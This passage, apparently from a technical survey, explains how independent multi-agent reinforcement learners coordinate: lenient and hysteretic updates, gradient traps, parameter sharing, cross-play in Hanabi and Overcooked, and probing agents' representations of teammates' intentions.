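
### Learners that expect the best from their teammates

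One remedy is to judge an action by something closer to its best result than to its average. In the extreme case, an agent remembers only the highest reward each action has brought. It then values a and c at 10 and b at 2, so it avoids b. But if one agent picks a and the other picks c, the team loses 100 points, so the agents also need a way to coordinate on one of the two.

*Hysteretic* learners are less extreme. They raise an estimate quickly after a good result and lower it slowly after a bad one. Suppose downward corrections are h times as large as upward corrections for the same error. Against a random teammate, the estimates in the penalty game settle where the two kinds of corrections balance. For h up to 0.1, this happens at

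(10 − 100h)/(1 + 2h) for action a, and 2/(1 + 2h) for action b.

With h = 0.05, the values are 4.5 for a and 1.8 for b, so the agent prefers a. It still prefers b if h is above 0.08. With a larger penalty, h would have to be smaller for the agent to prefer a.

*Lenient* learners ignore many low rewards early in training and fewer later. Early on, a low reward may only mean that the teammate was exploring. Later, when the teammate's policy has settled, it is better evidence about the action. If an agent updates its estimate using only the best of every three rewards from an action, then against a random teammate, action a averages 3.3 and action b averages 1.4. Using the best of every two is not enough in this game, because action a still averages −5.6.

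Optimism can mislead agents when rewards are random. Suppose a fourth action brings 12 or −12 with equal probability, whatever the teammate does. An agent that remembers only the best reward values this action at 12 and prefers it to a, although it is worth 0 on average. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that random rewards can mislead hysteretic learners and that lenient methods have proven more robust. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that when neural-network agents transported an object together for random rewards, lenient agents were more likely to reach the optimal policy than two kinds of hysteretic agents. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, designed their algorithm to overcome relative overgeneralization and still perform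 well when rewards and changes of state are random.

Garrido-Merchán describes optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learning as ways to select an equilibrium. Calculations like these justify those methods better than any convergence theorem does. But *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* presents an algorithm for independent learners that provably converges to team-optimal policies, even though the agents do not observe one another's actions. It evaluates policies with a variant of Q-learning and explores new policies on a slower timescale. The agents must see the full state of the environment, so the guarantee does not cover teams with separate, partial observations.

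### What gradient learning guarantees

Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, proved that when agents with separate policies each follow the gradient of the shared return, the team makes exactly the same updates as a central algorithm that adjusts all their policies together. The reason is that the probability of a joint action is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

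log π(a | h) = log π₁(a₁ | h₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Agent 1's parameters appear only in the first term, so the other terms do not affect its gradient. The agents must learn at the same time from the same rewards, but they do not need access to their teammates' actions.

In this sense, separate learners carry out a single search for a higher team return. But the search covers only joint policies in which the agents choose independently, and this restriction can create traps. In an example from Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, two agents each choose a or b. The team gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If the agents choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

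J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The derivative of the expected team reward is 3q − 1 with respect to p and 3p − 1 with respect to q. When both probabilities are below 1/3, both derivatives are negative, and gradient learning moves the agents toward always choosing b, which earns the team 1 instead of the 2 it would earn if both chose a.

Small simultaneous changes do not help either. If both agents start by always choosing b and then raise their probability of choosing a together, the reward falls from 1 to 0.67 at p = q = 1/3 and does not return to 1 until p = q = 2/3. A central controller can avoid this dip because it assigns probabilities to pairs of actions. Moving 1 percent of the probability from "both b" to "both a" raises its reward by 0.01 without trying the mismatched pairs.

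With exact gradients, the agents end up always choosing b if p + q starts below 2/3, which is true of two-ninths of all possible starting points. If p and q both start at 1/2, the agents reach the optimum. HAPPO's idealized guarantee of approaching Nash equilibria does not rule out the worse outcome, because both agents always choosing b is a Nash equilibrium.

### Local optima that are not equilibria

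In a one-step game where each agent can freely adjust its action probabilities, every local optimum of the team's return is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent had a better action available, shifting a little probability to it would raise the return. Every strict equilibrium, in which any agent that switches alone makes the team worse off, is also a local optimum. If each agent shifts a small probability ε to another action, the loss from one switching alone is proportional to ε, while any gain from two switching together is only proportional to ε².

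Peshkin and colleagues state the second result for policies with adjustable parameters in general, but their proof considers only changes by one agent at a time, so it misses cases where a joint change raises the return. For example, suppose the return is −x² − y² + 3xy, where x and y are the agents' parameters. Starting from x = y = 0, changing either parameter alone lowers the return, but changing both equally in the same direction raises it.

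They also show that the first result fails for such policies. Small changes to an agent's parameters may all lower the return even though some larger change would raise it. Gradient learning can then stop at a point where a single agent could still improve the return.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which partial observations make the gradient zero at a policy that is not an equilibrium. Agent 1 repeatedly chooses left or right, while agent 2 moves among three states that agent 1 cannot see. If agent 1 chooses left half the time, the gradient is zero and the team earns 2/3 per step, but choosing left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. However, 1/2 is the worst possible probability in this example, so after any small disturbance the gradient would point toward a better policy.

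Some equilibria are also easy to leave. In a game that Peshkin and colleagues tested, agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the team gets 10 if both agents pick the same action and −10 if they differ. If agent 1 always takes the safe branch and agent 2 would choose roughly at random on the risky one, neither can gain by switching alone. But the learned policies gave every action some probability, so the agents still occasionally visited the risky branch. These visits gave agent 2 a reason to commit to one action, which made the risky branch worthwhile. In all ten runs, the team ended close to the maximum of 10.

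### Removing the traps by keeping agents random

Zhang and colleagues propose rewarding randomness strongly enough to remove bad local optima. *Entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability over its actions. They add each agent's entropy, multiplied by a weight ι, to the team's return, which discourages agents from committing fully to one action. They prove that if the weight is large enough and the agents keep exploring all actions, their algorithm converges to the best value of this new objective, apart from approximation errors.

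In their two-action game, any ι above 0.75 leaves only one peak. With ι = 1, the peak is at p = q ≈ 0.80, where the team earns about 1.33. That is more than the 1 it would earn in the trap but well below the optimum of 2, because the agents still mismatch about a third of the time. Lowering ι later would let them commit to action a, but the theorem does not cover this. The small entropy bonus in MAPPO encourages exploration but generally does not meet the theorem's condition.

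### When one policy has to fill two roles

Parameter sharing restricts the search further if the agents have identical inputs. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, use a game with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both taxis use the same policy and choose the first group with probability p, the expected reward is

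1 + 2p(1 − p).

The best they can do is toss a coin, which earns 1.5. Two taxis with different policies can earn 2.

Emmons and colleagues prove that such a local optimum among shared policies is always a Nash equilibrium, even when agents may switch to different policies. If one agent could gain by switching to another action, all agents could shift a small probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is proportional to ε, while the chance that several do is proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the gain outweighs any harm from several agents switching, so the shared policy could not have been a local optimum.

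This means that the team can improve only if at least two agents change their policies. In the taxi game, if one taxi chooses by tossing a coin, the other earns 1.5 whatever it does. But if the first taxi shifts slightly and chooses home 60 percent of the time, the second earns 1.6 by choosing work and 1.4 by choosing home. Separate learners would then move toward different choices and reach 2, while training that keeps their policies identical cannot reach 2.

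Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a shared local optimum has this kind of instability if and only if it involves random choices. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, 36 to 60 percent of the best shared policies they found were unstable, depending on the game's size.

Deterministic policies can keep a team from finding a better division of roles even after its agents stop sharing a policy. In another of their examples, ten robots get 1 if all choose a, slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the others choose c, and 0 otherwise. Even if the second outcome were worth 2, robots that shared a policy of choosing b 10 percent of the time and c otherwise would reach it in only 39 percent of attempts, for an average reward of 0.77. Always choosing a is the better shared policy. Once the robots have settled on it, small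 changes to their separate policies only lower the reward, because all ten would have to switch at once to reach the better outcome.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the XOR game as a minimal example of the need for different roles. Two agents get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. This is the two-agent case of Kuba and colleagues' example, and giving each agent an index solves it in the same way. The paper also presents a policy-gradient variant that can learn a policy covering both solutions. Agents that choose independently cannot use both solutions without sometimes picking the same action.

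In practice, sharing a policy network among agents often helps. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO with shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft maps, with six runs per map. The shared version had the higher median win rate on all ten. The difference was less than one percentage point on two easy maps, but sharing raised the win rate from 13 to 91 percent on MMM2 and from 11 to 88 percent on 6h_vs_8z. StarCraft units that share a policy can still take different roles because they observe different things, and their pooled experience may let the shared network find a good policy in a training time too short for separate networks. These results therefore do not show that the separate networks were unable to represent a good joint policy.

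### The team as a single planner

A planner that knows the rules of the environment can treat the team as one decision-maker. If every agent sees the full state, the planner solves an ordinary single-agent problem in which each action is a joint action. If the agents have separate observations, the planner chooses a rule for each agent that states what to do after each possible private history, and tracks the probability of each combination of states and histories. Garrido-Merchán explains, drawing on earlier theorems, that the best plan in this larger problem has the same value as the team optimum and gives each agent its policy. The size of the problem limits the practical use of this approach. With eight possible private observations and four actions, an agent has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible rules, and three such agents have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step.

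Agents that ignore useful information may seem to have failed to learn, even when they have found the team's best joint policy. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a victim is behind one of two doors, and each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time. The team gains 10 points if both enter the correct door and loses 10 if both enter the wrong one. If the team loses 2 points when they enter different doors, both should follow their signals, which averages 5.36 points. If it loses 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best plan is for both to ignore them and enter a door fixed in advance, which averages 0.

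Separate learners may not find the best joint policy, even when a planner would. In the penalty game, the planner picks one of the joint actions worth 10. The learners settle on b, which is worth less but which no agent can improve on alone, so their joint policy fails the first condition for a single optimizer. Even learners that know all the payoffs need a common way to choose between "both a" and "both c".

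### The search and the policy it produces

Peshkin and colleagues' result supports describing gradient training as a single optimizer that searches locally and only among policies in which the agents choose independently. That description does not extend to the trained policies, which in the penalty game are just two rules for choosing an action. If the payoff for both playing b fell from 2 to −50 after training, agents with no information about the change would keep playing b. If training resumed, the lower reward would push them away from b.

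The same is true of an optimal policy, because two agents that always play action a need no information about the payoffs. Agents trained on many versions of the game, with the payoffs among their observations, could learn to choose differently when the payoffs change, because their reward during training would depend on doing so.

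## Whether trained teammates respond to one another

A team that behaves like a single optimizer adjusts when one of its members changes. Trained agents cannot do this in games where they all act once and at the same time, but in longer tasks an agent can observe what a teammate does and respond. Some researchers look for this response by measuring how much teammates' actions depend on each other in ordinary play, and others replace a teammate and measure how the score changes.

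### Measuring dependence in ordinary play

The audit by Tessera and colleagues, which found that only 43 percent of 37 scenarios needed memory for a high return, also measured how strongly trained agents depend on one another. The researchers trained independent PPO and MAPPO agents, with and without memory, ten times per scenario and without shared weights. They then applied four measures based on *mutual information*, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

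- *History–action relevance* is how much an agent's history tells us about its next action beyond what its current observation does.
- *Private information flow* is how much agent 1's history and observation tell us about agent 2's action beyond agent 2's own history and observation.
- *Action–action coupling* is how much two agents' actions at the same moment tell us about each other, given what both currently observe.
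- *Directed action information* is how much agent 1's past tells us about agent 2's next action beyond agent 2's own past.

The last of these comes closest to measuring a response. For an episode of T steps, it is

DAI(1→2) = (1/T) × Σₜ I( past of agent 1 ; action of agent 2 at step t | past of agent 2 )

Dividing this by the uncertainty about agent 2's action given its own past produces a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that, given only its own past, agent 2 is equally likely to go left or right. If also knowing agent 1's past always changes the odds to three to one in one direction or the other, the result is 0.19. In cooperative navigation, MAPPO agents with memory reached about 0.12. In a task where a speaker that knows the goal has to guide a listener that doesn't, the figure was above 0.15.

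The researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode to find the values the measures take when there is no real dependence. They counted a property as present if any agent's value, under any training method, exceeded the average for shuffled data. For memory, they also required a significantly higher return. The table shows the number of scenarios with each property.

| | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
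|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
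| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

SMAX is a simplified version of SMAC, and MaBrax is a set of simulated robots in which separate agents control each robot's joints. The multi-particle suite was the only one in which every scenario had all four properties.

Across all scenarios, influence over time was more common than same-moment coupling. Ten scenarios showed only influence over time, and four showed only coupling. The paper's abstract, however, describes coordination as frequently relying on brittle same-moment coupling rather than on influence over time. That description fits the original Overcooked, where all five layouts showed coupling and only two showed influence over time.

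Two of the measures, private information flow and same-moment coupling, also have a problem. Each agent chooses its action from its own history and observation, so once we know agent 2's, agent 1's information cannot help us predict agent 2's action. Private information flow should therefore be exactly zero in any such team, and same-moment coupling should be exactly zero between agents without memory. Positive estimates of private information flow most likely arise because the estimator does not fully account for what agent 2 knew. Shuffling the actions does not correct this error, because it also breaks the link between agent 2's own observations and its actions. The estimate may still track how unevenly information is spread, since it was positive far more often in Overcooked V2, which hides information from the players by design.

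Directed action information avoids this problem because it leaves out agent 2's current observation, through which agent 1's behavior can affect agent 2. But it can be positive even when neither agent is responding to the other. In a battle, for example, agent 1 may see an enemy one step before agent 2 does. Agent 1's past then helps predict that agent 2 is about to shoot, although agent 2 is reacting to the enemy and would shoot even if agent 1 were absent.

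Tessera and colleagues caution that their measures capture statistical dependence rather than causation, that the estimators are biased in small samples, and that the results describe the trained policies, not everything a task demands. In Hanabi, for example, memory brought no significant benefit, which they attribute to independent PPO and MAPPO failing to use it well.

### Teams that win without observing anything

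An agent that receives no observations cannot respond to its teammates, but its team can still win. Ellis and colleagues used MAPPO to train blind policies, which did as well as normal ones on some SMAC maps, including 3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, they did much worse than normal policies but still won often. Neither MAPPO nor QMIX learned a good blind policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

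The central critic still received information about the whole battle during training, so training could fit the units' action sequences to one another. Each unit later only had to carry out its own sequence. An observer who saw these units concentrate their fire might conclude that they were reacting to each other.

Ellis and colleagues also used the time step alone to predict the team value that QMIX had learned. For most of an episode, the error was only 5 to 10 percent of the average value. This suggests that for normal QMIX teams, too, every battle unfolded in much the same way.

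Besides randomizing the units and their starting positions, SMACv2 changes how far units can see and shoot. In an optional harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so the others may have to infer the enemy's presence from what that agent does.

Randomizing the start forces agents to use their observations, but agents may use these to track enemies rather than teammates. Tessera and colleagues found influence between teammates over time in two thirds of the original maps and two thirds of the SMACv2-style maps. The comparison included only three SMACv2-style maps, too few to establish whether the redesign made agents more responsive to one another.

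### Playing with partners from another training run

A more direct test is *cross-play*, in which researchers combine agents from separate training runs. If runs A and B each produce a first and a second player, the cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ × [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

where J is the expected return of a pair. The *self-play* score is what each pair earns with the partners it trained with. If cross-play is much lower, the agents depend on *conventions*, which are arbitrary agreements that work only because both partners learned them.

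*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point if both players pick the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, the highest possible reward. If each then plays with an agent from another run, they pick the same lever only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Agents from different runs would score 0.9 if they both chose the tenth lever.

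A team can therefore reach its optimum and still have a low cross-play score. A low score shows that the agents' policies depend on each other, and that a pair stops optimizing the team reward when one member is replaced. In the lever game, the agents cannot adjust to a new partner, but a game of Hanabi lasts long enough for a player to find out that its partner's hints mean something unexpected.

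In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained a dozen pairs with SAD, one of the best methods for the game at the time. The pairs averaged 23.97 out of 25 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one case, an agent hinted at a color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. A team loses one of its three lives when it plays a wrong card, and the game ends when it has lost all three. The scores suggest that these agents rarely adjusted to a new partner in time.

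### When one teammate is replaced

In games with more than two players, researchers can replace some teammates and keep others. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives results for three-player Hanabi. Agents trained with Other-Play, a method designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, averaged 23.98 points with their training partners and 17.36, or 28 percent less, in teams of three agents from different runs. Teams with two copies of one agent and one agent from another run scored higher than teams from three different runs. When bots that imitate human players took one or two of the three seats, the average was 12.18, about half the score with training partners.

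Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. With the best available self-play bot, people scored 9.15 on average and lost all three lives in 85 percent of games. With an Other-Play bot, they scored 15.75 and lost all three lives in 45 percent. The self-play bot had done much better in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random seed of their training run, averaging 20.99.

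The score may also fall because the new partner is a weaker player. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, separated the two explanations in Overcooked. They trained a network to imitate human players and used it as a stand-in for a human partner. They then trained a reference agent with this stand-in to estimate how much a well-adapted agent could score with it. Self-play agents did far worse with the stand-in than the reference agent did, so the partner's weakness does not explain the whole loss. Agents trained with a second imitation network, built from different human games, came closer to the reference.

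Carroll and colleagues describe some of the habits behind these results. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. If a human filled the bottom pot, the agent still waited for soup at the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected traffic to move in one direction at a given stage of the task. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person yielded.

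The researchers also recruited 60 people to play with the agents. Agents trained with the imitation network did significantly better with people than self-play agents did, but by a smaller margin than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. If so, a human–AI team can recover some of its lost return even when the agent does not adjust.

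Another of their experiments shows that an agent may pursue the team objective and still fail with a new partner. They tested a planning program that works out the best joint plan, carries out its first step, observes what the partner did, and then plans again. The program has the team objective built in, but it always assumes that the partner will follow the best plan from then on. It did very well with a copy of itself and much worse with the stand-in, largely because human players move more slowly than the plan requires. Its results improved when it had an exact model of the stand-in, but with an inaccurate model it got stuck in loops.

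We can't tell from a low score with a new partner whether an agent lacks the team objective or has the wrong expectations about its partner. Either way, the combined team doesn't behave like a single optimizer.

The partners in these experiments were other trained agents, people, or agents that imitated people, and none was meant to sabotage the team. Matiisen and colleagues' scripted agents, which always went to a fixed landmark, are closer to faulty teammates. An agent that copes with unfamiliar conventions could still fail with a partner that breaks down halfway through a task.

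### Changing the training but not the reward

These findings may reflect easy benchmarks or narrow training rather than the shared reward. That explanation is convincing for SMAC, where blind policies stopped working once the battles varied. It is less convincing for Hanabi, where cross-play scores were among the lowest even though the deck is shuffled for every game and no fixed sequence of moves can succeed.

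The results on narrow training are more favorable to the reply. Other-Play keeps the team reward but makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. In Hanabi, it randomly relabels the colors for each player separately in every game. One agent's red may be the other's blue, so they cannot agree that a red hint means "play your newest card". In the lever game, Other-Play relabels the nine equal levers, and the agents learn to choose the tenth.

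Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made a simpler change. They trained agents with ordinary independent PPO but increased the weight of its entropy bonus, which rewards random choices. In one of their examples, two agents each choose one of three actions. They get 2 points if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and lose 2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2. If either chooses action 3, they get 1 point. With a small bonus, each training run settles on action 1 or action 2 by chance, and pairs from different runs average 0. With a large enough bonus, every run favors action 3, which earns 1 point with any partner.

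They prove that a sufficiently large bonus always has this effect in an idealized setting with exact gradients and a separate set of action probabilities for every possible history. All runs then reach the same joint policy, which does not depend on arbitrary labels. After training, each agent takes its most probable action, so the randomness often reduces the team's reward only slightly. The table shows how both changes affected Hanabi scores.

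| Study | Training | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | SAD | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| | SAD with Other-Play | 2 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| | SAD with card prediction | 2 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| | SAD with both | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Forkel and colleagues | Independent PPO, entropy weight 0.01 | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| | Independent PPO, entropy weight 0.05 | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
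| | Independent PPO, entropy weight 0.01 | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| | Independent PPO, entropy weight 0.05 | 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

"Card prediction" is an extra training task in which an agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues also varied the network architecture between partners.

In each study, agents with nearly the same self-play score had very different cross-play scores. The team reward was the same throughout, so sharing a reward does not force agents into conventions that only their training partners understand. It does not discourage such conventions either, because during training agents get the same reward whether or not a stranger could follow their conventions.

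A high cross-play score shows that agents are compatible, but it is not evidence that they respond to each other. Even an agent with a completely rigid policy can be compatible with copies of itself. In Forkel and colleagues' theorem, all training runs end with the same joint policy, so a partner from another run behaves just like the familiar one and the agent has nothing to adjust to.

Cross-play usually pairs agents trained with the same program, which makes them more alike than agents built by different teams would be. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much this matters. They built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, tested them in a cooperative game called Yokai, and discarded 11 whose self-play scores were too low. In the remaining versions, agents scored an average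 of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. For Other-Play in Yokai, the usual test is therefore a reasonable substitute for testing agents with partners from different implementations of the same learning method. It is little evidence of how they would play with people or with agents trained in other ways.

More randomness does not always help either. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only at entropy weights so high that the agents no longer learned to play effectively. A small game illustrates the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can either end the game for 1 point or lose 8 points to show the animal to Bob, who earns the team 10 points if he names it correctly. Showing it earns a net 2 points with any sensible partner. But when training makes Bob's choices random enough to prevent arbitrary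 codes, he names the animal incorrectly too often for showing it to be worthwhile, so Alice ends the game.

### Training with varied partners

Agents have a reason to learn to respond if they train with many partners who behave differently. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that distinguishes responsive players from rigid ones. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Each Alice has her own code for turning numbers into letters. Bob gains 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for guessing wrong, and gets 0 for passing. The number is then revealed.

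If all 24 one-to-one codes are equally likely, a Bob who always decodes the letters in the same way is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per round on average. A rigid Bob therefore does best by passing every time and scoring 0. A responsive Bob can pass the first time he sees each letter and remember the number revealed afterwards. The chance that a letter is new in round t is (3/4)ᵗ⁻¹, so he averages about 12 points over the 16 rounds, whatever the code.

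Training with varied partners does not guarantee a responsive agent, even if responding would earn the team more. Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with pools of different Alices. As the pool grew, Bob had more trouble adapting and settled on a static compromise between the codes. They argue that this compromise is a local optimum that is easy to learn, whereas adapting requires several strategies and a long memory. Their alternative groups partners by how well they do in cross-play with one another, trains a specialist for each group, and uses another network to infer which group a new partner belongs to. In Overcooked, this method outperformed a single agent trained with the whole pool, by a margin that grew with the size of the pool.

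Training can also vary the environment. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, and Jha and colleagues later found that self-play across many generated kitchens improved play with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this approach in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, using a game where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained on a single layout failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. Self-play agents trained on many layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners, so varied environments had not prevented them from forming conventions.

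Zhang and colleagues then combined both kinds of variety. They first trained a pool of self-play agents on many layouts, including copies saved early in training as less skilled partners. They then trained a new agent with this pool on many layouts, and also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what the partner will do. With new partners in new layouts, this agent earned about twice as much as self-play agents trained on varied layouts alone. Leaving out the prediction task clearly lowered its cross-play scores in Overcooked.

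In the same study, 73 people played Overcooked in two kitchens that the new agent had never trained on. They scored significantly higher with it than with any of the five other agents, although four of those had trained on these kitchens. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. The ratings are subjective, but together with the higher scores they are better evidence of responsiveness than cross-play between near-identical agents.

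All of these agents learned to adjust to a partner while training on a team reward, so a shared reward does not prevent such learning. They adjusted because a rigid routine earned less when partners changed. An ordinary team that always trains with the same members lacks this pressure. None of these studies trained the same agents on individual rewards for comparison, so they cannot show whether a shared reward makes rigid habits more or less likely.

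A shared reward can also limit how varied training partners are. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an Overcooked kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Self-play agents trained on the team reward all make onion soup, however much their other habits differ. An agent trained with these partners never meets one that makes tomato soup, and it spoiled the tomato soup a human partner was trying to cook. The paper recommends adding training partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the team's score.

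## What individual agents represent

An agent that adjusts to a new partner might do so because its network tracks what the team still needs, or because it has learned a larger set of fixed responses. Looking inside the network can help to tell these apart, but an agent can represent several different things. In the landmark task, one agent's network might encode

- its *role*, such as "go to landmark 3";
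- a *partner's intent*, such as "agent 1 is heading for landmark 2";
- the *team's progress*, such as "two of the three landmarks have an agent on them";
- the *team objective*, which is to have an agent close to every landmark and to avoid collisions.

An agent can encode roles, information about its partners, or the team's progress without encoding the others. Experiments have found evidence that agents encode roles and information about partners, but there is less evidence that they encode the team's progress. No published experiment seems to test directly whether an agent trained on a team reward has learned the team objective.

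### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, researchers freeze a trained agent, let it play, and record the activity of one layer of its network together with the fact they want to predict. If that fact is which of three landmarks a teammate will end up on, the probe computes a score for each landmark k:

sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the list of activity values, wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the right landmark tends to get the highest score. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on episodes not used in training.

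The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself. Suppose a teammate usually goes to the nearest landmark. Finding that landmark from coordinates requires comparing distances, which no weighted sum of the coordinates can do. If a linear probe can predict the teammate's landmark from a hidden layer but not from the agent's inputs, the agent's network has done part of the calculation.

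A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If a teammate goes to landmark 3 in 99 percent of episodes, a probe that always answers "landmark 3" is right 99 percent of the time without reading anything from the network.

### Why an agent may not use what a probe can read

Suppose a layer has two units with activations h, and the network computes its score for moving left as u · h, with u = (3, 0). The second unit tracks a teammate's destination perfectly, so a probe with weights w = (0, 1) reads the destination without error. But the agent's action depends only on the first unit.

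An intervention can reveal this. If researchers add the probe's direction w to the activity with strength α, the score for moving left becomes

u · (h + αw) = u · h + α(u · w).

In the example, u · w = 0, so no edit along w changes the action. However, a failed edit does not prove that the agent ignores the teammate's destination, because a third unit might hold another copy that the agent uses and the probe does not read.

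Researchers can also set selected units to zero or remove selected directions from a layer. Almost any damage can make an agent perform worse, so they need to compare the result with the effect of removing a similar number of random units or a similar amount of random activity.

A small experiment in a blog post shows how much the results of probes and interventions can differ. Cao (2026), in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, trained two agents on a 9-by-7 grid with three corridors, each leading to a different goal. Each agent receives its own goal privately and can learn the other's only by watching it move. If both enter a bottleneck at the same time, they collide and receive a penalty.

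A probe of agent A's memory predicted which corridor agent B would choose. Its macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, rose from about chance (0.344) at the start to 0.903 by step 5. Cao then added the probe's direction for a chosen corridor to agent A's memory during live episodes. The probabilities of A's next action shifted slightly, but its longer-term behavior did not change. Only edits toward the right-hand corridor shifted the probabilities more than a random edit did.

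The post's explanation, given in the equation above, is that the direction that best predicts the corridor is probably not the one the policy uses. Agent A may also spread the information over many dimensions of its 2,016-value memory.

The high F1 score is hard to interpret. By step 5, agent B may already be close to its corridor, and the post gives no score for a probe of the raw observations, which would show how much the network added. The two agents also share one network, and Cao warns that the readable intent could be an artifact of this. The score starts at chance, so the information about B's goal probably comes from watching B. But the network also has to steer agents toward each of the three goals, so its layers may separate the corridors for that reason, whether or not agent A uses the information to coordinate.

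### Predicting where teammates will go

Matiisen and colleagues trained their three landmark agents with MADDPG, the method from Lowe and colleagues' paper. Each agent has its own policy network, and during training it also has its own critic, which receives all agents' observations and actions. The policy networks have two hidden layers of 128 units each and no memory. After 100,000 training episodes, they froze the agents, recorded 4,000 more episodes, and trained separate probes for each of the 25 time steps.

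The reward formula in the 2018 paper has no minus sign before the distances, so taken literally it would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes a reward for covering landmarks and the trained agents do go to them.

With the standard training method, each agent developed a favorite landmark, so always guessing the same landmark for an agent often predicted its destination well. The researchers therefore probed agents trained with a modified method that shuffled the agents' order in every episode. The first-layer accuracy of 50 to 70 percent mentioned earlier comes from these agents. In the longer journal version, published in December 2022, Matiisen and colleagues give a range of 55 to 80 percent. That analysis included only episodes in which each of the other agents covered just one landmark.

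Several comparisons help to interpret these numbers:

- The second hidden layer gave lower accuracy than the first, possibly because it is closer to the agent's choice of action and keeps less information about others.
- The agent's own actions predicted its teammates' destinations at close to the chance level of 33 percent.
- The agent's own final landmark was generally easier to predict than its teammates'.
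- Accuracy was above chance even at the first time step, and it rose during the episode.

The result for the agent's own landmark is evidence that the network encodes where the agent is going. The results for teammates less clearly show that it infers their intentions. An agent observes its teammates' positions but not their velocities, and without memory it can't compare their positions over time. Any information the probe finds about where teammates are going must therefore come from the current layout. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the early predictions may rest on the assumption that each agent goes to the closest landmark.

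They also explain why accuracy never reached 100 percent, even at the end of an episode. An agent choosing its destination needs to know whether its intended landmark will be free, but not which teammate is going to which of the other two.

The experiment shows that the hidden layer contains information about teammates' destinations. Because the experiment did not include an edit to that layer, it does not show that the agents act on this information.

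### A role that can pass for the team objective

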